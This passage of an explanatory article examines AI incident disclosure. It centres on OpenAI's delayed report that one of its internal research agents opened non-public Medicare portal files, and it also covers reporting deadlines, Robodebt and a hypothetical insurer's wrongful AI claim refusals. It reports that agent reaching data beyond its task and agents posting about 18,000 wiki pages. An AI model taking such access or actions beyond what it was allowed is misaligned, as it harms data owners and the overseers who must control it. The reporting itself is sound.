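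OpenAI waited about four weeks in that position in 2026. On 18 June (early on 19 June in eastern Australia), one of its internal AI agents, which it had asked to research medical spending, opened non-public files in a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events that followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released in November.

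| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 84 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security team reads the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the weakness in the portal | 89 |

OpenAI sent the email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office and national cyber security officials heard about it nine days after it arrived. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

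The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but that he had concluded "it is better to inform even with partial information". Checking facts takes time, and a vague warning can waste the recipient's time, but Services Australia needed to know only which portal to examine. For those four weeks, it had no reason to repair a weakness that someone else might also have found. Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered the access without the email. At the same hearing, Anthropic said it would notify the Australian authorities of a similar incident within days or sooner.

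OpenAI has also begun a look-back far larger than the insurer's. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), the company is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. In October it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data, partly with its own models, and it had notified more than 100 organisations. A search by AI will miss some incidents, as the insurer's monitor does. OpenAI also did not start with a list of those affected, as the insurer did with its refused customers, and organisations that never noticed the agent can't ask for a review.

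### Telling the authorities

On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that Australia would require AI companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. The government plans to introduce the legislation next year, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). The official recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), was only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting within a fixed time. The government accepted all 18 recommendations but did not publish the review's findings.

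A new regulator could penalise companies that fail to notify the government "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Nobody has yet defined "rapidly" in days, and existing rules differ widely.

| Rule | Who reports, and what | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| FCA notification rules | A British financial firm, about a significant rule breach or a risk of serious harm to customers | Immediately |
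| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | A bank, insurer or other financial firm, about a major computer incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and at most 24 hours after learning of it |
| UK and EU data protection law | An organisation that controls personal data, about a breach that puts people at risk | 72 hours where feasible |
| EU AI Act, once its high-risk duties apply | A provider, about a serious incident | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for the most widespread incidents |
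| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A developer that signed it, about a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |

A five-day limit would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare incident by 17 August at the latest. Some incidents don't fit any of the categories. OpenAI's agents also wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes this incident as neither clearly a security breach nor clearly serious harm. OpenAI said in September that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

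Most of these rules would also not cover the insurer's 520 refusals, which involve neither leaked data nor a computer failure, though the FCA's rules probably do. Most of the other deadlines start when the organisation becomes aware of the incident, which rewards organisations that don't look for incidents. The FCA partly avoids this problem by requiring a report as soon as a firm has information that "reasonably suggests" a serious failing. Australia may also try to address it. One recommendation is to explore legal protection for those who report promptly, and another is to consider a criminal offence for AI developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models.

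### Repair, and what money cannot repair

The insurer owes each customer the £2,000 plus interest. At 5% a year, interest on a payment three months late is £25. But a customer who put £2,000 on a credit card at 24% during those months has paid about £120 in interest, so the insurer should ask customers what the delay cost them. It should also correct every record of the refusal, including those in any shared claims database that other insurers use to set premiums. If the insurer already knows what it owes, it should pay without waiting for the customer to apply.

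Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple arithmetic rather than AI, shows how much harm can remain after a refund. From 2015 the government divided people's annual income in tax records by 26, treated the result as their fortnightly earnings, and compared it with the income they had reported each fortnight while on benefits. A student who earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months while earning nothing, would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. People then had to disprove the debts, sometimes with payslips from years before. Staff had previously carried out about 20,000 such checks a year, and at its height the scheme began about 20,000 a week.

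Officials had several warnings. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging in this way would not be lawful without new legislation. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not by itself prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme. In 2018 an outside law firm doubted the scheme's legality, but officials left the advice in draft. The government stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, when it conceded a court case.

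Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government had a record of every debt, so it had been able to start refunds in 2020 without requiring people to apply. The settlement he approved added A$112 million, including legal costs, or less than A$300 for each person wrongly pursued.

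A Royal Commission reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Two mothers had told it that their sons took their own lives after the government pursued them for debts. Others described fear, shame and the effort of fighting a debt they didn't owe. The commission uncovered evidence that officials had known about the legal problem. This evidence helped claimants reopen their 2021 settlement over the same debts, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

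### Testing the fix

The confirmed wrongful refusals are the best test of a repair. The insurer should keep 100 of them away from the people making the repair. If the repaired system then decides all 100 correctly, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its failure rate on claims of that kind is no more than about 3%. Staff also need to test claims that the AI was right to refuse, because a system that approved every claim would pass the first test. The insurer can then start using the repaired system on a small share of current claims and add the 100 cases to its permanent tests for updates. OpenAI similarly said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.

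### When delay adds to liability

Prompt repair usually lowers what an organisation has to pay, because people have less loss to recover, but it doesn't erase the original breach. Under the Compensation Act 2006, an apology or an offer of redress does not by itself amount to an admission of negligence in English law, so an organisation has one less reason to hesitate before making either. American federal courts generally don't admit later repairs as evidence of negligence. The FCA can also reduce a penalty if a firm reports a problem quickly and puts it right.

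British insurance contracts made since May 2017 include an implied term that the insurer will pay valid claims within a reasonable time. Late payment can therefore itself be a breach, and the customer can claim for any further loss it causes. An insurer has a defence while it has reasonable grounds to dispute a claim, but a misread invoice seems unlikely to count.

Discovering a fault late is a breach if reasonable monitoring would have found it sooner. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* predicts that future disputes will examine whether the organisation had appropriate testing and monitoring. The insurer's own records could be decisive. Over 26 weeks of random checks, reviewers who recognised 70% of the errors they saw would have found about five of the 520 wrongful refusals, with less than a 1% chance of finding none. The insurer would therefore have to explain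 why nobody had connected those five. It would have a better defence if the fault had caused only one error a week, because random checks would then have had about a 76% chance of finding nothing. But a claimant could still argue that the insurer should have bought the monitor 26 weeks earlier.
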